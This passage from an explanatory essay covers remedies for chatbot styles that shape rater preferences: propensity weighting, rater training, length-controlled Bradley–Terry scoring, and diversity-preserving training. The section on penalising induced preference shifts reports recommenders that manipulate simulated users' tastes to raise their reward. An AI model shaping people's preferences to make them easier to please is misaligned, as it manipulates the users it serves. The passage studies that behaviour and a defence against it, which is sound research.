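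Schnabel and colleagues showed that unweighted ratings can make the worse of two sets of predictions look better. They used film data in which they had filled in every missing rating, so they could calculate the true errors. The first set of predictions was off by an average of 0.102 stars and the second by 0.026. Measured only on the ratings that users would typically have supplied, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173. The first set predicted five stars for some one-star films, but people rarely rate films they dislike, so few of these errors were counted. Weighting the ratings recovered both true errors almost exactly.

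It also helped with real ratings, reducing the average squared error of predictions on randomly chosen items from 1.89 to 0.99 for songs and from 1.20 to 1.09 for coats. The researchers had to estimate the probabilities in both cases, and for songs this required a small sample of ratings of random songs. Chatbot developers would face the same difficulty, because they control which answers appear but not who clicks. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System (2020)* describes estimating such probabilities as an open problem outside simple cases.

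Weighting corrects for what people had the chance to rate. It does not undo a change in their taste.

Randomly assigning defaults would also make it possible to weight the groups equally, so that the more common default doesn't dominate the average. Suppose 90% of users have lists as their default and choose lists 58% of the time, while the other 10% have paragraphs and choose lists 48% of the time. The raw average is 57%, but weighting the two groups equally gives 53%. This is the average taste under the two defaults, which is still not the taste people would have had with no exposure.

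### Teaching raters how to choose

Developers can also influence how raters turn their likes and dislikes into a choice. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple game. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of partial routes.

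People can judge a route by the points it has earned so far or by how good the driver's decisions were. The two can conflict, for instance when a route collects a coin but heads away from the goal. An algorithm that assumes people are counting points will learn the wrong preferences if they are judging decisions.

The researchers taught ten people to count points and another ten to judge decisions, and compared each group with ten who received no such training. Both kinds of training strongly shifted people's choices in the intended direction. Only the training in counting points carried over to an unfamiliar game, perhaps because judging decisions was more tiring.

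Changing only the question had a smaller effect, in groups of nine people. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no clear difference. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider where the vehicle ended up, but the question moved them significantly towards judging the decisions. These results are less certain than the p-values suggest, because the groups are small and the statistical tests compare individual choices, of which each person made many.

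Clearer instructions could make chatbot ratings easier to interpret. If half the raters choose the answer they enjoyed reading and half choose the one they would act on, their disagreement is weak evidence about the answers. Asking every rater the same question would remove that confusion. A developer could also ask raters to ignore layout when judging accuracy and to rate it separately.

The same methods can put the developer's opinion into the data. If a company thinks lists look cluttered and trains its raters to mark them down, its records will show that people dislike lists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express preferences but not the underlying preferences. They could set those preferences because they had taught participants the scoring rules, but nobody has a scoring rule for a good chatbot answer. If people form their preferences while answering,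 training raters may create new preferences instead of clarifying existing ones.

Good instructions don't guarantee better training either. People taught to count points did so more consistently, but a reward model trained on their choices performed worse than one trained on the control group's. The researchers suggest collecting separate datasets under different instructions. A chatbot developer could give a random half of raters a neutral question and publish both results, so others could see how much the wording affected the final preference.

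### Adjusting for style in training and evaluation

A style-controlled comparison estimates how much a visible feature influences raters and then subtracts its effect. With length as the feature, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

```
log-odds of choosing A = (quality of A − quality of B)
                       + γ × (length of A − length of B)
```

Suppose raters choose model A's answers over model B's 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. A's answers are 200 words longer, and across many comparisons each extra 100 words adds 0.15 to the log-odds. Subtracting 0.30 for the extra length leaves 0.11, so raters would choose A about 53% of the time if the answers were equally long.

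The developer has to list the relevant features in advance, and any feature left off the list, such as an encouraging tone, still affects the quality score. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality. Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data requires the same kind of list.

The adjustment can overcorrect for drift because it removes people's whole preference for length, including any they had before they used a chatbot. To remove only the part acquired since then, the developer would need to know how much length matters to otherwise similar people who haven't used one. If each 100 words added 0.10 for those people, the acquired part would be 0.05 per 100 words, and subtracting it would leave A winning about 58% of the time.

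Other methods are meant to keep training from discarding uncommon answers. *The Diversity Problem in Preference Learning* describes F‑GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes smaller updates on problems the model already solves consistently. This helps preserve rare correct solutions, which ordinary training can gradually eliminate. The method needs a way to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so it doesn't transfer easily to tone or layout, where a developer would have to decide which variety was worth keeping. Like mixing in reference data, preserving variety limits how far a shift in the ratings can grow but doesn't remove it.

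### Penalising influence on preferences

The lead author of the study of Bob and Diana had proposed a more direct remedy two years earlier. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a model on records of what users saw and picked. They use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then train the recommender to maximise

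```
value under users' current preferences
  + ν₁ × value under their initial preferences
  + ν₂ × value under the preferences they would have formed
         if the recommender had shown random items
```

When the two added terms have zero weight, the recommender can increase its reward by making users easier to please. The added terms reward it for choosing items that users would also have valued without its influence. The test of this method used simulated users and weighted all three terms equally.

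| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences formed with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans further ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans further ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty best satisfied users' preferences at each moment, but its choices had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced the value under current preferences by 30%, a large loss for a company that depends on engagement. The researchers designed the simulated users so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating them, so these figures don't show how large the problem or the loss would be in a real product.

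The method requires knowledge that chatbot developers lack. They would have to specify how preferences produce choices, and learn from past records how exposure changes preferences. In the simulations, a learned model of users ranked the recommenders correctly but made the unpenalised one look much better than it was. Developers would also need a baseline. Random items can roughly stand in for having no recommender, but even a random arrangement is a choice for a chatbot, as it is for the cafeteria. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their penalty would discourage some harmless changes. It could discourage a tutor from introducing the student to worked examples, for instance.

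### Which link each remedy breaks

The remedies act on different links in the chain, and each leaves a way for the default to keep its influence.

| Remedy | Link it weakens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Asking users to choose | People keep the default | The chosen style can still shape taste |
| Varying the default | Exposure changes people | Drift towards whichever styles the developer includes |
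| Showing unlike answers | Exposure changes people; the change enters the data | Features that all the answers share |
| Asking before showing a draft | Exposure changes people | Tastes formed in earlier sessions |
| Raters with little exposure | The change enters the data | Exposure to other chatbots and AI-written text |
| Weighting by chance of display | The change enters the data | Changes in taste among the people who rate |
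| Training raters and rewording questions | The change enters the data | The developer's own view of a good answer |
| Style-controlled comparisons | The change enters the data | Features nobody thought to measure |
| Preserving variety in training | Training strengthens the default | The original shift in the ratings |
| Penalising induced shifts | Exposure changes people | Errors in the model of users and the baseline |

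A developer worried about both the users and the data needs remedies at more than one point in the process. Removing a preselected option does not address problems that come from hired raters, and users whose tastes have already moved are not helped by correcting the data.

Randomly varying the default style supports several of the other designs. It gives every style a chance of appearing, which weighting requires. It exposes groups of users to different styles, so a developer could estimate how much of their preference for longer responses comes from exposure. It also produces the varied records that a model of changing preferences would have to learn from. A developer that shows everyone the same style can't recover this information later, however many ratings it collects.
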